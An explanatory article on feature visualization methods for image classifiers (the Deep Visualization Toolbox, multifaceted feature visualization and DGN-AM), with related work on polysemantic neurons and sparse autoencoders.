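# The Deep Visualization Toolbox, multifaceted feature visualization and DGN-AM

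## How can one see what a neuron in an image classifier responds to?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a probability for each of a fixed list of categories, such as "gorilla" or "bell pepper". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to make the answers more accurate. Nobody can tell what a given part of the network does from the weights alone.

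In 2015 and 2016, Jason Yosinski, Anh Nguyen, Jeff Clune and colleagues published three methods for seeing what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. The Deep Visualization Toolbox shows a network's activity live beside synthetic images that excite its neurons. Multifaceted feature visualization makes a separate image for each kind of input that excites the same neuron. DGN-AM, short for deep generator network activation maximization, uses a second trained network to generate an image that excites the neuron.

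### Neurons, channels and CaffeNet

A neuron is a unit of a network that combines numbers from the layer below into a single number, its activation. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Researchers often call the whole channel a neuron, since the filter does the same computation at every position.

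All three methods used CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. AlexNet's success on the ImageNet photo collection in 2012 set off much of the later work on deep learning. CaffeNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The first five of its eight layers, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional and keep the spatial layout of the picture. For example, conv5 has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid of activations. The next two layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 neurons each and no spatial layout. The last layer, fc8, has one neuron per category, and a function called softmax turns its 1,000 activations into probabilities that add up to one. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the correct category is missing from CaffeNet's top five predictions for 20.1% of pictures, compared with 18.2% for AlexNet.

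### Searching for pictures and making them

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. These photographs are called dataset examples, and researchers usually look at the top nine. Hubel and Wiesel used much the same method in the 1950s, when they showed a cat different pictures and recorded which ones made a cell in its visual cortex fire.

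A photograph contains many things, though, and the neuron may respond to only one of them. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced an activation back to the pixels, a technique known as deconvolution. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, down to the image. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small window (max pooling), the reverse pass put that value back in its original position. It then removed negative values and applied the layer's filters in transposed form. The top nine photographs for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolution views showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

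Deconvolution still needs a photograph to start from. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that the space of possible images is vast, and many that would excite a neuron may not be in any collection.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, dropped the restriction to existing pictures. They held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the image instead, looking for

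x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of its pixel values. They called this activation maximization; later writers often say feature visualization. The bound on size matters. A first-layer neuron adds up weighted pixel values, so a suitable image with twice the contrast gives roughly twice the activation, and without a bound there is no best image at all. With the bound, the best image for such a neuron is simply a copy of its filter, up to scale.

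No formula gives the image that most activates a deeper neuron, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent to search for it. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel, giving how fast the activation would rise as that pixel's value increases. They started from random pixels, moved every pixel a small step along the gradient, and rescaled the pixel values so that their overall magnitude matched the average of the training examples. They repeated these steps until the activation nearly stopped rising. The final image is the neuron's preferred image.

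They tested the method on small cases, using networks trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. It worked surprisingly well on these. Most runs for a given neuron, from nine random starts, ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. Most patterns also excited their own neuron more than its neighbours.

### Why plain gradient ascent ends in noise

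On a large photo classifier, the same idea produces unrecognizable images. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues maximized CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output from a random start, with no constraints on the image. The network classified the resulting picture as a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static to a person.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already shown in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a network can assign a high probability to a class when a person can't recognize anything in the image. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the results were unrecognizable, and they called such pictures fooling images. They also found fooling images without gradients, using an evolutionary search that mutates images at random and keeps those that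 score higher. After 5,000 generations, this search had produced regular patterns with a median confidence of 88.11% across the ImageNet classes. A person would not have named the class from most of these patterns, though many contained a distinctive feature of it, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier is trained to tell classes apart, so it only has to divide the space of images into regions. A class's region may be much larger than the part of it that real photographs occupy. Gradient ascent changes the image to increase the classifier's confidence, and nothing in the procedure steers it towards the part that contains photographs.

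This explains why strange images arise, but not why their texture is typically high-frequency, with fine patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the toolbox, offers a tentative reason. In conv1, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns. To use both, conv2 probably needs larger weights on the fine-pattern channels. The gradient passes back through those same weights, so it would be larger for fine detail than for coarse.

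Later work points to a different part of the network. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, identified pooling and strided convolution (moving a filter several pixels at a time) as an important part of the cause, because each creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues found that high-frequency content in the gradient of ResNet-50, a deeper classifier than CaffeNet, jumped at each max-pooling step, even when the network was untrained. Replacing max pooling with averaging reduced it. They were studying gradients on real photographs for a different kind of explanation, but activation maximization follows the same kind of gradient. Since an untrained network hasn't learned larger weights for fine detail, their result makes the 2015 hypothesis less necessary, though it doesn't rule it out.

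Architecture alone can't explain the noise either. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained some ResNet-50 networks in the standard way and others with adversarial training, which alters each training picture by the small change that most harms the network's answer and trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly. They ran plain gradient ascent on neurons in the next-to-last layer, without constraining the image. The standard networks gave patterns that mostly meant nothing to a human viewer, while the adversarially trained ones gave easily recognizable features. So the noise reflects something about how ordinary classifiers respond to images, and isn't an unavoidable product of gradient ascent.

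However, someone studying an ordinary classifier has to work with it as it is. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes unconstrained ascent on pixels as producing noise. The usual remedy is an image prior, a rule or trained model that keeps the synthesized image close to natural images. A hand-written prior is called a regularizer.

### The Deep Visualization Toolbox

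Yosinski and colleagues released their toolbox as open-source software in 2015. A user points a webcam or loads a picture, and the program draws the activations of any chosen layer as they change. For conv5, the screen shows a 16 by 16 grid of grey squares, one for each of the 256 channels. Each square has the same spatial layout as the picture, so a bright spot at its upper left means that the channel is responding to something at the upper left of the picture.

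When the user selects a channel, the program enlarges its square and shows nine synthetic images from regularized activation maximization, the top nine patches from the training photographs, and deconvolution views of those patches. Another pane shows a deconvolution of the live picture, starting from the selected channel. The synthetic images and top nine patches come precomputed with the supplied network, so they appear immediately. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *DeepVis Toolbox* lists the last code change as January 2020.

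The live view lets a user test a guess about a neuron immediately. The best-known example is channel 151 of conv5. Its top nine training patches are all human faces, which suggests that it detects human faces specifically, but it also responded to a cat's face in front of the camera and to lions in a photograph. The researchers moved about and changed the scene, and found that the channel kept responding to faces across changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. ImageNet has no category for faces, and Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to detect them because they help it recognize other categories. They found similar channels on conv4 and conv5 for text, flowers and fruit.

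Channel 2 of conv5 responds most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine patches all show dogs. In the webcam feed, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Neither the top nine patches nor their deconvolution views contain any flowers, so someone relying on those would have concluded that the channel detects only dog faces. The synthetic images do show the flowers, though only partly. If one kind of picture excites a neuron slightly more than another, it can take all nine places in the list. The multifaceted method deals with neurons that respond strongly to several kinds of picture.

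The toolbox also showed that the network's class probabilities can be unstable on webcam video. On photographs from Flickr or Google Images, the network was often correct, with a probability near one. A webcam view of a person at a desk often contains none of the 1,000 categories, so the probabilities should be low and steady. They were low, but they changed constantly, often in response only to the camera's electronic noise. Layers fc6 and fc7 were also unstable, but much of the activity in the convolutional layers was steady. The response to a face on conv5 can therefore remain stable while the class probabilities change from one moment to the next.

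Yosinski and colleagues called channels like 151 "detectors", which is a strong description, since a good detector responds to most instances of its object and to little else. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues, including Anh Nguyen, tested this for object categories using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. Even the most selective neurons in conv5, fc6 and fc7 missed many pictures of their category, responded to many pictures of other things, or both. ImageNet has no face label, so the test doesn't settle what channel 151 does, but it is a good reason to read "face detector" as "responds strongly to faces" until somebody has counted the misses and false alarms.

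### Four regularizers

One way to restrain activation maximization is to subtract a penalty R(x) from the activation and maximize the difference, so that unnatural images lose points. Yosinski and colleagues used a more flexible scheme. After each step along the gradient, they applied an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the step size and ∂a/∂x the gradient. The operation can be anything that turns one image into another, including changes that don't correspond to the gradient of any penalty. The Deep Visualization Toolbox tried four operations, each meant to reduce a different fault in images made without such an operation.

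L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below one, r(x) = (1 − θ)·x, to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Zero stands for the average ImageNet picture, because the network subtracts that average from every input. As an invented example, take a single pixel whose gradient is always 2, with a step size of 1 and a decay of 0.3. Each step adds 2 and then keeps 70% of the total. Starting from 0, the pixel goes to 1.4, then 2.38, then 3.07, rising by less each time. It levels off at x ≈ 4.67, where x = 0.7(x + 2) and a step no longer changes the value. Without decay, the pixel would gain 2 at every step and grow without limit.

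Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones. This removes high-frequency noise directly but also softens edges that belong in the picture. Blurring takes more computation than the other three operations, so Yosinski and colleagues added a setting for how often to do it. Several narrow blurs in a row equal one wider blur, and the image changes little between steps, so a wider blur every fourth step, for example, works almost as well as a narrow blur at every step.

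Decay and blur make the image smooth and keep pixel values from becoming extreme, but faint patterns still fill the background. Nearly every pixel has some small effect on the neuron, so gradient ascent adds these patterns wherever they slightly increase activation. The other two regularizers clear the background. Clipping by norm computes the norm of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and sets pixels whose norm is below a chosen percentile to zero.

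Clipping by contribution asks instead how much each pixel matters to the neuron. The direct test would be to set one pixel to zero, run the network again, and record the change in activation. For an input of 227 by 227 pixels that means 51,529 runs for every step of the ascent. Yosinski and colleagues used a linear approximation. Near the current image, the activation changes by about the gradient times the change in the pixel. Setting a pixel to zero changes it by its whole value, so its contribution is roughly

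| Σ x · ∂a/∂x |

where the sum runs over the three colours. One backward pass through the network gives this figure for every pixel at once. The rule then zeroes the pixels with the smallest contributions. A bright pixel with a gradient near zero survives clipping by norm but not clipping by contribution.

Because the rule uses the absolute value, it also keeps pixels that strongly lower the activation, even though removing them would raise it. Gradient ascent is already changing those pixels, and the linear estimate is least reliable for large jumps, so the rule removes only pixels that seem to have little effect on the activation.

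### Three hundred settings, judged by eye

Each regularizer helps somewhat on its own, but too much of any one does harm. For example, too much decay makes the ascent fail, and too much clipping makes the images harder to read. To find good mixtures, Yosinski and colleagues drew 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images, and kept four combinations that complemented each other.

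| Combination | L2 decay | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Norm clipping (percentile) | Contribution clipping (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | no blur | no blur | 20 | 0 |
| 3 (preferred) | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

For the "gorilla" output, combination 1 shows only a few important regions, combination 2 shows fine-grained patterns, and combination 3 shows broader, smoother shapes. Yosinski and colleagues judged combination 3 the best single choice but thought viewers often learn more from all four together.

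The preferred combination of the four regularizers does no clipping and uses a decay of only 0.0001. With that decay, the toy pixel would settle at almost 20,000 instead of 4.67. Real step sizes and gradients differ from the toy's, but the blur seems to do most of the regularizing in this combination.

With these settings, the synthetic images show edges and corners in the early layers, and wheels, eyes, faces and bottles in higher layers. Images from different random starts vary more in the higher layers, with a large jump between conv5 and fc6. In images for some classes, such as beetles, one coherent structure spans more than 100 pixels. The researchers took this as a hint that a classifier stores more about whole objects than its fooling images suggest.

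The strength of these pictures as evidence depends on how people chose them. The caption of the figure covering all eight layers says its images were "hand picked to showcase the diversity and interpretability of the visualizations", and for most of the classes shown, the researchers selected four interpretable results. They also published one image for every channel of the five convolutional layers, so readers can see ordinary cases too. However, the people searching for settings chose the ones whose images looked recognizable to them. Yosinski and colleagues reported that a viewer can guess a neuron's class from a set of its images "in nearly every case", but they gave no count and ran no test with outside viewers.

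Making a preferred image more recognizable also lowers the neuron's activation. In the 2014 experiments on fooling images, adding regularization made the pictures clearer but slightly lowered the network's confidence in them. A regularized preferred image is a compromise between what activates the neuron most and what a person can recognize, and people chose the balance by eye.

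## How can the different kinds of image that excite one neuron be shown separately?

CaffeNet's "bell pepper" neuron has to respond to red, green and yellow peppers, whole or cut open, alone or in a pile. Activation maximization from a random start gives a single image for all of these kinds. Any kind of pepper raises the activation, so one patch of the image can become part of a red pepper while the patch beside it becomes part of a green one.

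The different kinds of image that excite one neuron are called its facets. Repeated runs by Erhan and colleagues suggest that starting again from different noise rarely reveals new facets. In 2015 Wei and colleagues blocked some of the paths along which the gradient passes back through the network. This sometimes brought out a different facet, but they showed only two facets for each output neuron.

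In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune varied the starting image. They sorted photographs into groups, averaged a few from each group, and started a separate gradient ascent from each average.

### The algorithm

For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through CaffeNet and record each one's fc7 code, the list of 4,096 activations in that layer.
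2. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the combinations of activations that vary most from photograph to photograph.
3. Lay the photographs out on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts images with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to its nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
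5. Average, pixel by pixel, the 15 photographs nearest each centre.
6. Run activation maximization from each of the ten averages.

The grouping uses fc7 codes because pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Two pictures of a red pepper on a white table can differ at almost every pixel if the pepper has moved, but their fc7 codes will usually be similar. The average of 15 photographs is a blur that keeps little more than a colour scheme and rough layout. Averaging 15 worked better than averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200.

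A hidden neuron has no class of its own, so the researchers took the 1,000 images or image patches that excited it most from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. They grouped them by the activations they produced in the neuron's layer. For a conv3 neuron, these are the 384 channel activations at one position.

For an output neuron, the first five steps use every training photograph in the class, even those that excite the neuron only weakly. The clusters therefore describe the photo collection, and only the last step can add information about the neuron itself.

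### Smoothing and centring

The ascent still needs a regularizer, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used total variation instead of the Gaussian blur of 2015. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels that rises from 0 to 10 has a total variation of 10, whether it rises gradually or in one sharp step. In a row that alternates between 0 and 10, each new pixel adds another 10. Reducing total variation therefore removes noise but, unlike blurring, can leave sharp edges in place. After each gradient step, a smoothing routine searched for a similar image with low total variation.

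"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" also used jitter, which keeps a canvas slightly larger than the network's input and optimizes a randomly placed window of it at each step. In the paper's comparison, images made with total variation alone looked just as good as those made with both total variation and jitter.

Neither method stops the ascent from filling an image with repeated fragments. A step along the gradient strengthens the ostrich already in the picture but also starts new ones, so the image often ends up with many heads. The researchers addressed this with center-biased regularization, which runs in five phases. The first three take 150 steps each, with weaker smoothing each time, while the canvas grows from 227 to 327 pixels across and the windows stay near its middle. The heavy smoothing at the start tends to leave one blurred object. The fourth phase sharpens only the centre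 for 30 steps, and the fifth covers the whole canvas for 10 steps to even out the sharpness.

For "milk can", this gave a single can with no setting. When the starting image was an average of photographs and had a blurry brown surface in it, the can appeared on a table. Center-biasing added little to the multifaceted images, perhaps because the averages they started from already had an object in the middle.

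### Facets by layer

Many of the resulting facets differ greatly. Those for the "movie theater" neuron showed rows of seats facing a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. Those for the "bow tie" neuron showed a tie on a white background, people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties.

Neurons in conv1 and conv2 had no visibly different facets. From conv3 upwards, the facets became more varied, first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face versus a pair of ostriches far away. This fits the general finding that higher layers respond to the same thing across larger changes in the image. However, the researchers picked the hidden-layer examples by hand and judged the variety by eye rather than measuring it.

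Two of the "grocery store" facets show rows of produce, and CaffeNet classified these images first as "custard apple" and "fig", and second as "grocery store". Many training photographs labelled "grocery store" show little but fruit, so a network could reasonably give high probabilities to both labels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune thought an ascent without regularization would surely have put "grocery store" first. Their regularized ascent kept the images close enough to pictures of fruit that the fruit classes ranked higher.

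### How much the starting image decides

If the ascent only sharpened its starting image, the facets would show nothing that wasn't already in the photographs. To test for this, the researchers took two photographs of the same class from different clusters, blended them in eight proportions, and started an ascent from each blend and from the two originals.

The results usually showed one facet rather than a mixture. For example, when the starting image blended ostrich heads against a blue sky with ostriches on a distant plain, the result was one scene or the other. When the starting image was an unblended photograph, gradient ascent kept the colours and the type of scene but redrew the birds and added more of them.

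Sometimes the ascent produced an image that showed neither of the facets it started from. When it started from a stuffed pepper, a cut-open pepper or a blend of the two, it seemed to produce a whole pepper. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with bell peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that the gradient leads towards them from almost any similar image. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the result depends on the network as well as on the starting photograph.

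The "ostrich" neuron provides a stronger test. The researchers clustered the validation images that excited it most, and several clusters contained hardly any ostriches. The ascent still produced images of ostriches when it started from an average of other birds, or from a cluster made up mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. So the starting image influences the colours, the layout and which facet appears, but doesn't determine the subject.

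The same result shows a weakness of the method. Leopards and lizards were among the images that strongly excited the ostrich neuron, but someone who saw only the synthetic images would not know this. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the validation set has only 50 photographs per class. At least 950 of a neuron's top 1,000 images must therefore have other labels, and many of those may excite it far less than an ostrich does.

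### The turtle with goggles

Neurons in fc6 and fc7 were harder to interpret. One fc6 neuron gave an image that looks like a turtle crossed with a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggests that it responds to things found underwater. But the wider set of images that excited it also included bells, human faces and trucks. Starting the ascent from an average of face images or of car images still produced a turtle with goggles.

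The researchers considered several explanations. The clusters might be impure, in which case using more of them would separate the turtles from the divers. The neuron might respond to an abstract concept, or to a simple shape such as a round, goggle-like outline. Or the network might store information in patterns across many neurons, so that one neuron means little alone.

To find out, they tried two attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a photograph contributes to an activation. Deconvolution's results were too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among the neurons below it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. It highlighted the outlines of sharks and divers, but also those of a metal bell and car wheels. This result fits the goggles explanation and the others about equally well, so the question stayed open.

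The number of facets was unresolved too. The researchers set the number of clusters, k, by hand, and k-means returns that many clusters however many kinds of image there really are. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that clustering can't supply the number, because a deep classifier maps most images of a concept to nearly the same direction. It instead measures how diverse each concept is, and rates "scale" as very diverse and "indigo bird" as hardly diverse at all.

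### A diversity term

In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote that starting from varied photographs had "limited success", without giving measurements. But in their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues used the same phrase for a list of methods for finding facets, including their own, and added that all of them require choosing extra settings.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert needed no photographs. They optimized several images at once and rewarded them for being different from one another. For each image they computed a Gram matrix,

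G_ij = Σ a_i(p) · a_j(p)

where a_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is minus the sum, over all pairs of images, of the cosine similarity between their Gram matrices. The ascent then maximizes the neuron's activation and this term together.

In an invented example, one channel responds to fur and another to eyes. An image with fur in one place and an eye in another, each with activation 1, has the entries (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the two places leaves the entries unchanged, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the swap is not rewarded. An image with fur alone has the entries (1, 0, 0, 0) and a similarity of about 0.71 to the first, so removing the eye is rewarded, provided the neuron still responds.

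Something similar happened with a neuron in GoogLeNet, a classifier also known as InceptionV1. The ordinary preferred image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur texture seemed a better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

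Pushing the images to differ can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responds to balls, this approach produced several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf balls. Photographs can separate such types more naturally. The researcher must still choose how many images to make, how different they should be and how to measure the difference.

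### Facets and unrelated concepts

The diversity term also revealed a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) re-examined this neuron, looking for a feature that the animals and cars might share. The synthetic images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, but no sign of a common feature. The paper calls neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) say that the supplement of the 2016 multifaceted paper and the 2017 Distill article were perhaps the first to identify such neurons explicitly in image classifiers.

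A multifaceted neuron responds to different forms of one concept, such as red and green peppers, while a polysemantic neuron responds to separate concepts, such as cats and cars. Clustering can't tell them apart, because it finds groups in both. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, contrasts a neuron for knives, forks and spoons with one for dice and poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" is still a subjective test. By that test, the turtle-and-diver neuron could count as either kind.

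Some neurons have very different facets but a clear common theme. OpenAI found a neuron in CLIP, its general-purpose vision model, that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Goh, Olah and colleagues developed the diversity method into "faceted feature visualization" for CLIP (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). This method shows a neuron's images under headings such as text, face, logo and nature. With fixed headings, researchers don't have to guess the number of clusters, but they can miss a facet they didn't list.

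### Why concepts share neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons can give each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and let the directions overlap.

Black and colleagues illustrate how a network can still distinguish the features. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron in the next layer could add A and B, subtract 1.5, and output zero if the result is negative (the numbers are invented). A cat's ear activates only A, giving 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the car neuron outputs zero. A car wheel activates both A and B, giving 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A cat's ear beside a dumbbell would also give 0.5, a false alarm,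 so the scheme works only if such pairs are rare.

On this account, making a better image for neuron A can't produce a single concept, because the concept of a car wheel belongs to A and B together. Researchers therefore began to look for the directions themselves, mostly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations, written as a vector e, from a long list of candidate directions d_k:

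e ≈ Σ z_k · d_k

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the coefficients z_k at zero. Each input must then be reconstructed from a few directions, although there are usually many more directions than neurons. Activation maximization can target each coefficient, just as it targeted a neuron's activation.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compared ordinary channels with sparse-autoencoder features in the same layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Visualizing one channel produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, while visualizing one autoencoder feature consistently produced strokes running from the upper left to the lower right. The dataset images that excited this feature shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the composition is hard to notice from those images alone.

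The starting image mattered here too. Both methods produced only noise when started from random noise, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from images that the generator made with the chosen feature amplified. For the diagonal feature, amplification alone gave no consistent diagonals, which suggests that the diagonals in the final images came from the ascent. The comparison covers one layer and was judged by eye, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski note that single features may still be multifaceted.

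It is also not settled how understandable such features are in general. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer a feature's concept from captions of image patches, then scored how well that concept predicted the feature's activations on other images. The usual measures of autoencoder quality did not correlate with this score or with one another.

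Sparse autoencoders can also split one concept into too many pieces. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped directions into blocks, so that a position within a block indicates which variety of a concept is present. In DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, one block covered both cabbages and cauliflowers. When they optimized images for a series of positions across this block, the pictures changed smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. A concept that varies continuously like this has no true number of facets, but k-means would still divide it into ten.

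## What changes when a generator network draws the image?

Hand-written regularizers make an image smoother, but nobody has a short rule for what makes a picture look natural. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a generator network trained on photographs as the image prior. Its method, DGN-AM, searches only among images the generator can produce.

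### Training the generator

The generator came from separate work by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, who also co-authored the DGN-AM paper. CaffeNet turns a photograph x into an fc6 code h, a list of 4,096 activations. The generator G learns to reconstruct the photograph from that code. The code leaves out much of the photograph's detail, so many images fit it about equally well, and the generator has to fill in what is missing.

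Training adjusts the generator to reduce three losses at once:

- The pixel loss is the squared difference between the generated image G(h) and the photograph x.
- The feature loss is the squared difference between the activations of the two images in pool5, the pooled output of conv5.
- The adversarial loss is −log D(G(h)). Here D is a discriminator, a network that learns alongside the generator to tell photographs from generated images, and D(G(h)) is the probability it gives that the generated image is real.

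A generator trained with the pixel loss alone minimizes that loss by outputting a blurred average of all the images that fit the code. The adversarial loss penalizes blur because blur makes a generated image easy to spot. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) got blurrier images when they left out the adversarial loss in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. The other two losses keep the output close to the original photograph, because a generator trained with only the adversarial loss could draw a convincing picture of something else.

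### Searching over codes

Once the generator is trained, its weights and the classifier's stay fixed, and gradient ascent changes only the code. DGN-AM looks for

h* = arg max [ a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ], with λ = 0.005

where a is the activation of the chosen neuron. At each step the generator draws an image from the current code and the classifier computes the activation. The gradient then passes back through the classifier to the pixels, and on through the generator to the 4,096 numbers of the code. A change to the code, unlike a change to a single pixel, alters the image only in ways that the generator can produce.

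The generator learned from the codes of real photographs, so it may draw poorly from a code with extreme values. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation images through CaffeNet and measured the spread, σ, of each fc6 neuron's activation. They then kept each number in the code between 0 and 3σ. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 outputs no negative values. If a neuron's σ were 2, for example, a value of 7.5 would be reduced to 6. This clipping improved the images substantially, but it limits each number separately, so it still allows combinations that no photograph would produce.

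The DGN-AM paper also tested generators trained to invert conv3, conv5 and fc7. The convolutional codes typically gave repeated fragments, while fc6 and fc7 gave much more coherent objects, with fc6 the best. Generators reconstruct a given photograph far better from a convolutional code, but that code already describes a consistent scene, whereas activation maximization has to build one from scratch. Each number in a convolutional code describes a small patch, so the ascent adjusts the patches without coordinating details such as the number of robins in the picture. Each fc6 neuron receives information from the whole image, and the code can represent an object's number, size and position. Another possible reason is that convolutional codes are much longer (conv5 has 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 activations), which may make the search harder.

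Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of steps, the step size and λ by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They reported "no correlation between the activation of a neuron and the recognizability of its visualization", without giving figures. If that holds generally, a clear image isn't evidence that the search has found what activates the neuron most, and activation can't be used to select settings that give recognizable images. That choice therefore still rests on human judgement, as it did for the hand-written regularizers.

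For hidden neurons in CaffeNet, DGN-AM and the multifaceted method often showed the same feature. DGN-AM gave more realistic colour and texture without starting from averaged photographs, but it drew human and animal faces badly. The researchers searched for the training photographs closest to their synthetic images, by pixels and by activations in all eight layers, and found no sign that the generator was copying the photographs.

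### Other networks

Training a new generator for every classifier would take a lot of computation, so it is useful to know whether one generator can work for several. The generator trained on CaffeNet's fc6 codes worked well for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, which has 2.5 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for the 50-layer ResNet-50, although both were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as CaffeNet. Architecture therefore seemed to matter more than the training pictures. These two networks are also deeper, which may weaken the gradient on its way back to the code.

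Results were intermediate for a network that classifies human actions in video. The synthetic videos jumped abruptly from frame to frame, which suggested that the network ignored the order of the frames. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's decision hardly changed.

### Does the image show the neuron or the generator?

A generator trained on photographs might draw whole, naturally coloured objects whatever the neuron responds to. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered versions of the same photographs. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs.

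They then ran DGN-AM on all three networks with the original generator. The images for neurons of altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. Those for neurons of normal classes in the same networks often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours. This rules out the simplest worry, that the generator forces every image to look like a normal photograph.

If a neuron barely responds to some property, its gradient contains little information about that property, and the generator can fill in whatever is usual in photographs. The altered classes can't reveal this, because each new network had to distinguish a normal brambling (a kind of finch) from an altered one. To do so, the first network's neurons had to become sensitive to how the bird's parts are arranged, or at least to the seams between the quarters. CaffeNet was never trained to make that distinction,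 so its "brambling" neuron might respond only weakly to the arrangement, and the generator could still draw a whole bird.

The second test concerned classes for which DGN-AM didn't draw a standard, or canonical, view, such as dogs that appeared as patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues took five of these classes: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. For each, they moved the photographs showing a standard view into a new class, then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. DGN-AM drew standard views for the new classes' neurons, including a whole bus with wheels and windows and a standing terrier. It drew much the same partial views as before for the neurons of the original five classes, which kept the remaining photographs.

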